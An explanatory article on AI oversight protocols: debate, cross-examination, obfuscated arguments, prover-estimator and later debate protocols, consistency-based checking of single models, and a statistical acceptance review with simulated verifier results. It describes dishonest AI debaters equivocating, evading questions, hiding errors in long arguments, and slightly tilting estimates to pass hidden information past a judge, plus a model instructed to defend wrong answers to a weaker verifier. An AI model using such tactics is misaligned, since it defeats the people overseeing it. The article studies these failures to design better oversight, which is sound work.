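*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems by having them argue against each other. Given a question, the two take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

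*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates cross-examination with a large change to a program. One AI system, the author, writes the change, and another, the critic, claims that a particular function returns the wrong value. The author traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes one call to an outside library. The author cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the version in use behaves differently. The judge only has to check the library version, which is much easier than understanding the whole change. But this works only if the author can't alter its earlier claims while the critic is narrowing the dispute.

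### The 2019 experiments

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debate with people in place of AI systems. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates in which one expert honestly defended the right answer and another defended a clearly worse one. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts.

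The team looked for questions that smart judges often got wrong and the debaters reliably got right. The debaters also had to understand why the answer was right. A question about slinky springs didn't qualify because videos showed what the springs did but the debaters couldn't find a convincing explanation.

The team wanted judges to identify the right answer more than 90 percent of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. They set the target this high because they wanted honesty to have a clear, systematic advantage. Their early free-text debates didn't come close to providing one. Smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate still didn't reliably reach the right answer.

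One reason was that dishonest debaters avoided being specific. In one exchange, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand, asked what "the density varying" meant, and added a new question to change the direction of the debate. Others ignored questions or called them too vague to answer. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had dealt with.

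The team responded with stricter rules. Each debater supported a position with two to four claims totaling no more than 250 characters. The opponent could object to any claim, and the debater then had to concede or challenge the objection, much as a speaker under Prakken's rules must defend or retract a claim. The next round covered a single challenged objection. The judge decided the whole debate on its final round, when the dispute should have been small.

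These rules made it harder to ignore an objection, but dishonest debaters could still exploit ambiguity. It is hard to define an unfamiliar concept in 250 characters, so a debater could make a vague claim and later give it whatever meaning was most convenient. The judge couldn't simply penalise vagueness, because honest debaters were vague too.

### Two ambiguous arguments

The write-up gives an example about prime numbers. There are four primes up to 10 (2, 3, 5 and 7), but the dishonest debater claims there are five, arguing that there are three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. When challenged on the first claim, the debater lists 2, 3 and 5, and when challenged on the second, 5 and 7. Both lists are correct on some reading of "between", but no reading makes the whole argument work.

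| End points that "between" includes | Three primes between 0 and 5? | Two primes between 5 and 10? | Would the two claims add up to five primes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Yes: 2, 3, 5 | Yes: 5, 7 | No: 5 appears in both lists |
| Upper only | Yes: 2, 3, 5 | No: only 7 | Yes |
| Lower only | No: only 2, 3 | Yes: 5, 7 | Yes |

If "between" excluded both end points, both claims would be false. This is another form of the X1/X2 argument from the backup example, but here the opponent could expose it by asking what "between" means.

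The iceberg example, which came up in the team's debates, is harder. An iceberg with a large air bubble floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so water spills out of the tub.

If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement increases because the ice sinks and more of it ends up below the waterline. But the air bubble no longer displaces water, so the total stays the same and nothing spills. If "the iceberg" means the ice and the air together, an increase in displacement would make the water spill, but there is no increase. The debater can use the first meaning to defend the claim that displacement increases and the second to defend the claim that an increase would make the water spill.

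An honest debater can explain all this, but explanations short enough for the debate didn't reliably work. The phrase the debaters needed, "the displacement due to the iceberg", had other ambiguities. "Due to" could refer to the ice under the water or to the water that the weight of the ice pushes aside. "Weight" had two possible meanings, and "displacement" could include displaced air. Even after one ambiguity was settled, a dishonest debater could exploit another.

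### How cross-examination works

Barnes and colleagues' solution was to let a debater question an earlier version of the opponent. With AI debaters, it would work like this for the iceberg:

1. The dishonest debater writes that the iceberg's displacement increases. The system saves a copy of the debater as it was at that moment.
2. Later, the opponent notices the ambiguity and sends the copy a question of up to 200 characters: does "the iceberg's displacement" refer to the ice and air below the waterline, or only to the ice?
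3. The copy answers in up to 200 characters. It has seen nothing that came after its own statement, so it doesn't know which claim the opponent plans to attack.
4. The opponent can repeat the question a moderate number of times, for example ten. The copies can't communicate with one another.
5. The opponent chooses an answer and quotes it to the judge.

If the copies consistently answer "only the ice", the opponent can attack the conclusion, because more ice under the water doesn't mean that more water is displaced in total. If they consistently answer "the ice and the air", the opponent can attack the claim that displacement increases, because the air escapes instead of sinking. If the copies disagree, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction.

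The copies might also refuse to choose. The team hoped the opponent could then rephrase the question and, if that failed, quote the refusal as evidence of evasion. A debater who says a claim is neither true nor false shouldn't be able to rely on it later, since the opponent can quote that answer.

In the prime-number example, the honest debater asks what "between 5 and 10" means in terms of the symbols for "less than", "greater than" and "equals". The answer is greater than 5 and at most 10. Only one prime, 7, fits, so the claim that there are two is false.

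In the backup example, the administrator had to ask what "complete" meant before she objected. With cross-examination, the question can come late in the debate, because a copy of the debater from an earlier point answers it.

Cross-examination is easy to arrange with language models. The software can query the same model with the earlier messages of the debate removed from its context, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, describes cross-examination as erasing the opponent's memory of the debate and asking it to commit to whether a proposition is true or false.

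Letting the questioner choose which answer to quote can make an honest debater look dishonest. If a dishonest debater's copies give a contradictory answer 30 percent of the time, ten questions will produce at least one contradiction in 97 percent of cases. But if an honest debater's copies misread the question only 5 percent of the time, ten questions will still produce at least one wrong answer in 40 percent of cases. Some models are less consistent than that, as Claude Haiku 4.5 was on Huang and Zhang's long arithmetic problems. A judge who sees only one quoted answer can't tell a mistake from a change of meaning, so showing the judge all ten answers would be safer.

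The team found cross-examination promising in several practical examples, but these are too few to establish that judges would reach the 90 percent target.

### Why it extends debate in theory

Researchers also measure debate by the hardest problems it could settle if both debaters played perfectly. Suppose a debater lies about the result of a computation with a million steps. The opponent asks for the state of the computer's memory halfway through. At least one half of the computation must contain an error, so the opponent picks a faulty half and asks for the memory state at its midpoint. After 20 rounds, only one step is left, which the judge can check.

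This procedure handles very long computations, but only if the judge can read each state in full. In theory, it lets debate settle every problem in the class PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

If each state is a table with a billion entries, the debater can only describe it, for example as "the table after 500,000 steps". Many different tables fit that description, so the debater can use the same trick as with "the iceberg". If the opponent attacks the first half of the computation, the debater can fill in details that follow from the beginning. If the opponent attacks the second half, the debater can fill in different details that lead to the claimed result.

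With cross-examination, the opponent can ask a copy of the debater for a single entry, such as the value in row 7,000 after 500,000 steps. The copy isn't told which half is in dispute, so it can't adjust the value to fit. The copies can answer consistently only if they all work from one fixed version of every table. In effect, the debater commits to the entire computation at the start, although nobody writes it down and the judge never reads it. The opponent can then trace the error to one step and show the judge the few entries that matter.

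As Brown-Cohen and colleagues recount, Barnes and Christiano showed that cross-examination extends the problems debate can resolve from PSPACE to NEXP. In a NEXP problem, every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time, which can double with each small increase in the size of the problem. The proof may be too long for anyone to read. NEXP includes all of PSPACE, and most researchers believe it includes more.

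This result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. It also assumes that the honest debater can predict how the opponent's copies will answer, because both debaters are copies of the same model. Neither assumption holds fully in practice, and the first causes serious problems.

### Cross-examining people

Nobody can copy a person as they were ten minutes ago, so the team devised two substitutes for debates between humans.

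In the backtracking version, the debaters tell each other as much as they can about how they would answer questions. If a debater gives an unexpected answer, the debate returns to the round the question was about. The debater confirms the answer, and the two replay the debate from there. Once they can finish without backtracking, each must have been able to predict the answers that mattered, which has much the same effect as a commitment. The method depends on good faith, because a debater who expects to lose could keep backtracking forever.

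The other version uses teams of two. One member of each team leaves the room while the other two debate and write notes, hidden from the judge, about what they mean. A debater who suspects that an opponent has adjusted a definition to suit the argument can issue a challenge. The opponent's absent teammate then gives a definition based on the notes from before the disputed point. If the challenger's teammate can tell which of the two definitions came from the opponent's teammate, the challenger wins. A team that has kept to one meaning should produce two definitions that are hard to tell apart. Barnes and colleagues had not tested this version and expected it to need work.

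Readers who commented on the write-up pointed out that a blind guess is right half the time, so a team that expects to lose should always challenge. A team with a 20 percent chance of winning would raise it to 50 percent by challenging. The threat of losing the debate for a wrong guess wouldn't deter such a team, because it would probably lose anyway.

One reader called this a fatal flaw and suggested yes-or-no questions, with the challenger winning only if the two teammates answered differently. A spurious challenge to a consistent team would then usually fail. But a challenger could ask something so obscure and irrelevant that two honest teammates might disagree. Dishonest teammates could also agree beforehand to answer "yes" to everything. Another comment suggested randomly reversing the question for one of them, so that one is asked "is the animal a dog?" and the other "is the animal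 not a dog?"

The objection applies only to the team game, since nobody has to guess when AI copies answer the questions. But a questioner who can pick one answer out of ten has a similar incentive to try a baseless challenge and hope for a mistake.

Barnes and colleagues had other concerns, which also apply to AI debaters. A dishonest debater might avoid saying anything specific enough to quote. The team thought this would be difficult, since an argument needs specific claims to make progress, but they didn't rule it out. A losing debater might also force a draw by delaying the debate or confusing the judge, and cross-examination could provide new ways to do this.

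They also suspected that the game has no equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies that no player can improve on by changing only their own. A debater does best if its copies agree with one another but the opponent, also a copy, can't predict them. The write-up compares this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where teammates want to coordinate without revealing their moves to the other team. Without an equilibrium, training might never settle on honest play.

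### When a consistent argument hides an error

A dishonest debater can stick to a single argument, without changing position, and make the error too hard to find. Barnes ran into this while playing both sides of a debate about whether water squirts farther from one pipe than from another. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure. On the honest side, Barnes was fairly sure the argument was wrong but couldn't say which step was wrong.

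Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the obfuscated arguments problem with a large number that is the product of two secret primes. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody has published a fast way to find the factors of such numbers. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, splits the range of possible factors into intervals, and says that none of them contains a factor.

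The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but not which one. If the honest debater picks an interval at random, the dishonest debater splits that interval and makes the same claims about the parts. With ten intervals per round, six rounds narrow the range to a millionth of its original size, so a random search has about a one-in-a-million chance of ending in the interval that contains any particular factor.

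Cross-examination doesn't help here because the copies can say "no factor" about every interval without contradicting one another, and "factor" and "interval" aren't ambiguous. The honest debater could point to the fast test in this case, but most subjects have no equivalent. Without one, it can tell the judge only that one of the claims must be wrong. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long, correct argument, and the judge may be unable to tell the two situations apart.

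According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, obfuscated arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments. Cross-examination can show that a debater has kept to its claims, but that doesn't prove the claims are true.

### What later protocols make debaters commit to

*Doubly-efficient debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) avoids obfuscated arguments by requiring a much larger commitment at the start. One debater writes out the complete argument, with every step in a form that a human could check. The other names one step that it says is wrong, and the judge reads only that step and the parts of the argument it depends on. If the argument contains an error, an honest opponent can find it by working through the steps, which takes about as much effort as producing the argument properly. The method is called doubly efficient because both the debaters and the judge can work efficiently.

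Some steps depend on human opinion, so the protocol can also make a debater commit to a probability. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example, a model reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out any with a clear methodological flaw. For one study, it estimates a probability of 3/4 that a human would find such a flaw. If the opponent disputes this estimate, human raters examine the study. The model wins if the share who find such a flaw is close enough to 3/4.

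The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it can still be very large. If errors in the estimated probabilities change the probability of the final answer by no more than the same amount, the judge would need about 20 million ratings by the published formula to settle one disputed estimate, with a tolerance of about 0.17 percentage points. Any practical version would have to accept a much weaker guarantee. The protocol is also limited to arguments that a debater can write out in full. For the program change, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works.

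*Prover-estimator debate* (2025) lets debaters re-examine only part of the argument. The prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the estimator commits to a probability that each is true. The prover then picks one and says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. In the next round, the prover breaks that claim down further and the estimator gives new probabilities. The prover earns a reward if these are inconsistent with the earlier probability and it correctly predicted the direction of the error. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the new probabilities.

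An estimator therefore takes a risk if it says a claim is 90 percent likely and then gives probabilities for the claim's parts that imply 40 percent. None of the earlier rules attached a risk to silently changing a stated confidence.

Prover-estimator debate weakens obfuscated arguments. Suppose the prover's argument contains 100 claims, one of them false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each claim a 99 percent chance of being true. To gain an advantage, the prover would have to pick a claim for which that estimate is badly wrong, but it doesn't know where the error is. The estimator can therefore win without finding the false claim.

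An estimator can also defeat some correct arguments in this way. If a conclusion depends on 100 claims all being true, a small doubt about each can be enough to reject it. The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only stable arguments, in which small errors in the supporting claims have little effect on the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of published studies find effective. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before they lost their majority.

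A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the paper's main theorem caused by the original definition of stability. The corrected guarantee still holds only on average over many questions, and the computation it allows the estimator grows exponentially with the number of claims per round.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) improved on this with a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem. Alice, the first debater, breaks her claim into smaller ones and commits to whether each is true or false. If Bob, the second debater, shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, she loses. Otherwise, he picks one of the smaller claims at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each could affect the conclusion. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that a human can judge directly.

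Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her claim and that a majority is enough. If she is wrong about the majority, at least 17 of the 66 don't support it, so checking one of them at random has about a one-in-four chance of finding a false answer. If she says that only 50 of the 99 papers support it, a single mistake could overturn the majority. Bob can then object that the argument is too sensitive, and she loses even if she is right.

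With a one-in-four chance of success at each of three levels, a single debate has at least a 1-in-64 chance of exposing a false claim. Raising that chance to 99 percent would take 293 debates, but checking everything would mean judging 970,299 final claims if there were 99 smaller claims at each level. Bob doesn't need to know where the error is, but Alice's answers must be fixed before he chooses one, or she could adjust whichever answer he picked.

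The protocol has two main advantages over prover-estimator debate. Its guarantee applies to every individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator's winning strategy could depend on the prover it faced. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it can use human judgement only by asking for verdicts. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) instead explores having an AI system prove its answers to a verifier without an opponent.

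All these proofs assume that each small claim has a definite answer, or at least a definite probability, that a human can supply. In ordinary language, "this paper supports the claim" may have neither until somebody decides what counts as support. A debater who has committed to "true" could still choose later what the claim means. These protocols would therefore need cross-examination or agreed definitions to deal with equivocation.

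Debaters can also exploit the tolerance in the rules. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge accepts any probability that is close enough to the right one, so a debater can tilt many estimates slightly in the same direction and still win. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that these tilts can convey information about something the judge never asked about, and that the amount can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose checking several consecutive rounds together for a persistent discrepancy. A claim that weakens in small steps needs a similar check against the original claim.

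### A test with recent language models

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a simpler kind of debate on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A proposer gave an answer and argued for it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. For comparison, the judge also heard from a proposer alone. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers.

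| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) |

Debate helped three of the five judges, mainly by making them less likely to accept wrong answers. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct answers, and the judge checked the critic's points for itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking when a critic was involved. For example, gpt-oss-20B worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82 percent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one. The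 researchers acknowledge that five pairings are too few to be sure that these differences explain when debate helps.

Rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge reached the same verdict with or without them 94 to 99 percent of the time. The researchers therefore suggest a procedure that uses less compute, with one answer, one independent critique and one verdict.

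The study didn't test whether debate catches shifting claims. Its rules prevented debaters from switching positions during a round, and there was no cross-examination. The disputed answer was also a finished program or a completed grid, which stays the same whichever part the critic attacks. The rebuttal result is therefore weak evidence about debates over a phrase like "the iceberg's displacement", where a debater's meaning may become clear only after several questions.

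## Questioning a single model about a fixed claim

Debate works best when the second AI system is about as capable as the first and has a reason to expose its mistakes. *How to Avoid Debate* argues that real systems may not meet these conditions. An overseer can instead question a single model and either look for conflicting answers or run checks that a false claim has a known chance of failing.

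### Looking for conflicting answers

*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) automates the search for conflicting answers. One model acts as the examiner and another, or the same model with a different prompt, acts as the examinee. The examiner receives a claim, such as "the Greek god of marriage is Hera", and writes questions about it. It writes follow-up questions based on the answers for up to five turns, then labels the claim correct or incorrect. In the Hera example, the examinee's answers named Hymenaeus as the god of marriage, so the examiner labeled the claim incorrect.

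With ChatGPT as both the examiner and the model being examined, and a majority vote over three examinations, the method caught 76 to 84 percent of false claims on four sets of factual questions. Between 82 and 87 percent of the claims it rejected were false. Asking ChatGPT whether it was sure caught only 18 to 36 percent of false claims. In about 15 percent of ChatGPT's examinations, the examiner reached no clear verdict, and the researchers counted those as rejections.

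Most of the improvement that Cohen and colleagues attribute to follow-up questions may come from majority voting. On one set of questions, GPT-3's F1 score was 68.3 without follow-ups, 68.5 with follow-ups in a single examination, and 78.0 with follow-ups and a majority vote.

The examiner in *LM vs LM* decides what counts as a conflict. In *Cross-Examiner*, Villa, Chang and colleagues (2025) instead work out in advance which answer the model must give to be consistent. In their main example, one guest at a charity dinner donates items for auction and another hands out flyers. Asked "Who is giving?", the model picks the guest with the flyers, explaining that the donor was "giving items" and the other guest was "giving information".

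The system extracts subject-predicate-object relations, such as "second guest / was / handing out flyers", from the question and the explanation. It then looks for four patterns, in the order shown here, and turns the best matches into yes-or-no questions.

| Pattern | Relations in the example | Question | Required answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chain from the question to the explanation | The donor was donating items; donating items is giving items | Does donating items imply that the donor is giving items? | Yes |
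| Two relations about the same person | The second guest was handing out flyers; the second guest was giving information | Is handing out flyers the same as giving information? | Yes |
| One relation from the explanation | Donating items is giving | Is donating items giving? | No |
| One relation from the question | The second guest was handing out flyers | Is the guest who was handing out flyers giving? | Yes |

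Finally, the system puts the questions to the model and compares its replies with the required answers. This can test more than a record of past claims can, because the questions can cover consequences the model never stated.

The required answers can contradict each other. In the example, the donor was giving according to the explanation, but the model's final choice implies that the donor wasn't. A model that gives the same answer to both questions about donating, whether "yes" or "no", therefore fails one comparison. The contradiction existed before any questioning, and Villa and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't detect a mismatch between an explanation and its final answer.

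The researchers tested the quality of the questions on 20 explanations from one model. A question got the top score if it was clear, could be answered yes or no, could expose a contradiction and came with the right required answer. At least two of three raters gave the top score to 18 of 40 questions (45.0 percent) from the best version of Cross-Examiner and 23 of 60 (38.3 percent) from the best version that left everything to a language model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Cross-Examiner failed to produce a usable question or answer 30 percent of the time, compared with 6.7 percent for the other version. The study doesn't report how many contradictions the questions exposed.

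### When false answers agree

Both methods rely on a model contradicting itself after it makes a false claim. In one examination by Cohen and colleagues, the examinee had claimed that an octahedron has eight corners, when it has six. Asked about this, the examinee repeated the claim and added that three edges meet at each corner. Both statements are true of a cube, so there was no contradiction for the examiner to find.

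This seems to be a common way for the method to fail. In Cohen and colleagues' sample of cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had also answered at least one of the examiner's questions wrongly about 80 percent of the time. They suggest that the examinee may have learned many false facts that support one another.

Asking a model the same question again doesn't expose errors that it repeats every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied wrong answers that a model repeated in all 15 additional attempts in *Too Consistent to Detect*. Larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer errors that varied between attempts than smaller ones did, but about as many consistent errors. On the consistent errors, a detector based on disagreement between attempts did about as well as guessing, and sometimes worse. Checking answers against a different model was more useful. Llama 3.1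 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong.

Asking a model about related facts also reveals more than repeating the same question. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, its accuracy fell to 33.8 percent. Models kept their correct answers more often when they also answered questions about related facts correctly. When simulated peers pressured the reasoning version of Qwen3, its accuracy fell by 11.3 points on the facts where it did best on related questions and by 22.6 points on those where it did worst.

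Catching a consistent falsehood requires checking at least some answers against something outside the model. *PICON* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) does this for chatbots that play a person, such as a simulated student or patient. The system asks ten background questions and 40 linked follow-ups, then repeats the first ten. It also searches the web for the places and institutions the chatbot mentions, so it can catch a simulated student who consistently claims a degree in a subject that the named university doesn't offer.

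Kim and colleagues score chatbots separately on avoiding evasion and avoiding contradiction, then take the harmonic mean of the two scores, as F1 does with precision and recall. A chatbot that answers half the questions and never contradicts itself scores 0.67, and one that always replies "I'd rather not say" scores 0. None of the eight groups of chatbots they tested matched the overall consistency of 63 human participants.

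### A review that can end in acceptance

These methods can find faults, but they don't tell an overseer how much questioning is enough to accept a claim. Zhang and colleagues provide a rule for this, using the same kind of conference schedule as in their earlier example. A review works as follows:

1. The overseer fixes the claim and the records it refers to. They also choose δ, the highest acceptable chance of accepting a false claim, and a maximum number of rounds.
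2. In each round, the overseer chooses a check, and the model supplies the details needed to carry it out.
3. If the check fails, the overseer rejects the claim.
4. If it passes, the evidence grows. The overseer accepts the claim once the evidence reaches 1/δ, which is 20 when δ is 5 percent.
5. If the rounds run out first, the overseer rejects the claim.

A rejection here means only that the claim hasn't earned acceptance. The claim may still be true.

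The value of a passed check depends on two numbers. The first, *q*, is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the overseer carries out correctly, however the model answers. The other, *c*, is the lowest chance that the overseer does carry it out correctly. A false claim therefore fails with probability at least *c*(1 − *q*), and passes with probability at most

*q̄* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

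The evidence starts at 1, and each pass divides it by *q̄*. A pass therefore raises the evidence a lot when a false claim would usually fail the check.

The protocol has two guarantees. If the claim is false, then whatever the model does,

P(accept) ≤ δ

The overseer can stop as soon as the evidence reaches the threshold without weakening the guarantee, because evidence for a false claim behaves like a gambler's money. Each check is a bet that multiplies the money by 1/*q̄* with probability at most *q̄* and otherwise loses it all, so on average the gambler never gains. A gambler who starts with £1 and makes only such bets has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching £20.

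If the claim is true and the model is honest, then

P(accept) ≥ *a*₁*c*₁ × *a*₂*c*₂ × … × *a*ₖ*c*ₖ

Here *a* is the lowest chance that the model gives an adequate answer in a given round, and *k* is the number of rounds needed to reach the threshold.

The guarantee against false claims doesn't assume an honest model, but *q* and *c* must hold after every possible conversation. This includes conversations where the model gives accurate answers in a form designed to confuse the overseer, so an average success rate from a user study wouldn't establish *c*. The guarantee for true claims requires that an adequate answer and a correctly executed check always produce a pass, and that *k* rounds fit within the budget. Neither guarantee requires the rounds to be independent.

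Accepting a claim at δ = 5 percent also doesn't make it 95 percent likely to be true. Suppose a model produces 1,000 schedules, of which 900 contain a conflict, and the overseer carries out every check correctly. Up to 45 faulty schedules could pass alongside the 100 sound ones, so almost a third of the accepted schedules could be faulty.

### Counting the checks

Suppose a schedule must meet 20 requirements and violates one. For each check, the overseer picks a requirement at random, regardless of earlier picks, and judges it without error. Each check then has a 0.95 probability of missing the conflict. The chance that every check has missed it is 0.95⁵⁸, or about 5.1 percent, after 58 checks and about 4.8 percent after 59. The evidence, which is the reciprocal of that chance, therefore passes 20 at the 59th check.

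Drawing requirements at random is a poor way to review such a short list, since checking each of the 20 requirements once would settle whether the claim is true. When a false claim might violate only one requirement, random draws always take about three times as many checks as the list has entries. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about a schedule with 100 requirements.

Random checks save work when a conclusion can be false only if there are many errors, as in Alice's debate about the 99 papers. Suppose a model labels 3,000 customer complaints, marks 70 percent as billing complaints, and reports that most are about billing. If that conclusion is false, at least 600 labels, or one in five, are wrong, so the chance that 14 randomly chosen labels are all correct is at most 4.4 percent. Fourteen checks would give the same limit for 300,000 complaints.

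*How to Avoid Debate* builds its proofs on this property, which it calls robustness. In one of its protocols, the model first sends a checksum, a short value calculated from all its recorded answers, which makes it hard for the model to change those answers to suit the checks. The paper suggests making human judgements more robust by asking several people and taking the majority view. It also cites a proof that no single-model method of this kind can cover every computation that relies on outside judgements. If the conclusion depends on every answer being right, the verifier has to check them all.

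### When the overseer makes mistakes

Human errors affect the two guarantees very differently. This table applies the formulas to the 20-requirement schedule, with δ at 5 percent and a model that always answers adequately.

| Checks the overseer executes correctly | Passes needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a sound schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 59 | 100% |
| 99.9% | 59 | 94% |
| 99% | 60 | 55% |
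| 90% | 66 | 0.1% |

An overseer who makes a mistake in one check out of ten needs only seven more checks to keep the same protection against a faulty schedule. But a sound schedule has to pass all 66 checks, and a single misread time or inadequate answer from the model can end the review. If the model and the overseer each succeed 99 percent of the time, the guaranteed acceptance rate falls from 55 to 30 percent. The real rate could be higher, because some mistakes still result in a pass.

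Doing each comparison three times and taking the majority result would help if the mistakes were independent. At 99 percent accuracy per comparison, this would raise the guarantee to about 98 percent but triple the work.

It is better to use a check that exposes errors more often. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that multiplies two large tables of numbers, **A** and **B**, and claims that the result is **C**. The overseer picks a random list of zeros and ones, multiplies it by **B** and then by **A**, and compares the result with **C** times the same list. If **C** is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time. Five checks, each with a new random list, are therefore enough, because a wrong **C** passes all five at most one time in 32.

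They compare this with multiplying the tables directly, using assumed figures for human reliability.

| Method | Highest chance of accepting a wrong result | Lowest chance of accepting a right result |
|---|---|---|
| Five random checks | 3.3% | 91.1% |
| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |

If a method must accept at most 5 percent of wrong results and at least 90 percent of right ones, only the five random checks qualify. Four checks would accept wrong results too often, and six would reject right ones too often. This comparison assumes that each small check is much easier to do correctly than the full multiplication. If the full multiplication were only half as demanding as assumed, it would also meet both targets.

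The guarantees also cover only one review, so each revised schedule brings a new 5 percent risk. A model that submits 20 faulty schedules in a row could have more than a 60 percent chance of getting at least one accepted. An overseer who expects up to 20 attempts could set δ at 0.25 percent for each, which would take 117 perfect checks instead of 59.

### Questions that earn no evidence

The overseer might also ask the model why it put the panel after the keynote. A model can answer this equally well whether its schedule is faulty or sound, so the answer has no known chance of exposing a conflict. In the formula, *q* is 1 and the evidence stays the same. If such answers counted as evidence, a model could gain acceptance just by explaining itself fluently.

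Clarifying questions are still useful for deciding what to check next, although each one uses a round. The overseer should ask what the claim means before starting the review, because an answer that changes the claim forces them to start again.

A pass is harder to credit when the overseer asked the question because of a suspicion. An overseer who notices that Lee has two sessions close together will want to check them, but the model's answers may have steered the overseer towards sessions that are fine. Zhang and colleagues solve this by choosing the question at random with a fixed probability in every round. The model has no information about whether a question came from a random draw or a suspicion, and every pass earns the same reduced credit. With 20 requirements and a random draw half the time, a perfect overseer would need 119 passes instead of 59.

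The review soon becomes impractical as the list of requirements grows. Zhang and colleagues calculate that reviewing a schedule with 100 requirements would take 1,663 passes, assuming a random draw one time in five and correct execution 90 percent of the time. With a budget of 20 rounds, the review would reject every schedule, including good ones.

### Simulations with a second model as verifier

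Nobody has yet tested the protocol with human overseers. Zhang and colleagues instead report simulations in which one model, the prover, gives an answer supported by three to five smaller claims, and another model, the verifier, accepts the answer, rejects it or challenges its weakest part. Most of the runs come from *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026). The results show whether an answer is more likely to be correct when the verifier accepts it and the prover never changes it. They don't test the two guarantees, because the verifier doesn't use random checks or an evidence threshold.

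The questions were multiple-choice. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and the simulations used 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a harder test covering many academic fields.

| Prover and verifier | Test | Correct, if accepted unchanged | Correct, all other answers | Wrong first answers accepted unchanged | Right first answers accepted unchanged |
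|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | GPQA | 93.5% | 51.1% | 7 of 47 | 101 of 151 |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA | 97.6% | 62.8% | 2 of 45 | 83 of 153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | GPQA | 97.3% | 90.7% | 3 of 8 | 109 of 190 |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | HLE | 59.0% | 31.0% | 110 of 298 | 158 of 215 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | HLE | 15.2% | 22.3% | 134 of 417 | 24 of 96 |

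Answers accepted without revision were clearly more accurate than the rest in three of the five combinations. For Gemini on GPQA, the difference could be due to chance, and Flash-Lite failed to accept 81 of the prover's 190 correct first answers. With Sonnet and Haiku on HLE, accepted answers were slightly less accurate, though this could also be chance. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't evaluate at all. Even the stronger pair on HLE accepted more than a third of the prover's wrong answers.

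Sedoc and colleagues give lower figures for Sonnet and Haiku on GPQA. In their main run, 84.2 percent of accepted answers were correct, rising to 89.9 percent when the prompt required at least one challenge. Sampling eight answers from Sonnet and keeping an answer only when all eight agreed did slightly better, at 91.5 percent, but used more calls to the model. The two methods made partly different mistakes, and 96.3 percent of answers that were both unanimous and accepted unchanged were correct.

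Zhang and colleagues also told Sonnet to defend wrong answers. Haiku accepted 12 of 198 such answers, and 18 of 198 when Sonnet was told that its verifier was a smaller model. Both rates are lower than the 7 in 47 for Sonnet's honest mistakes on the same test. But the deliberate errors included answers to easy questions, while honest mistakes tend to fall on hard questions, which Haiku is also more likely to get wrong.

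### Claims without a suitable check

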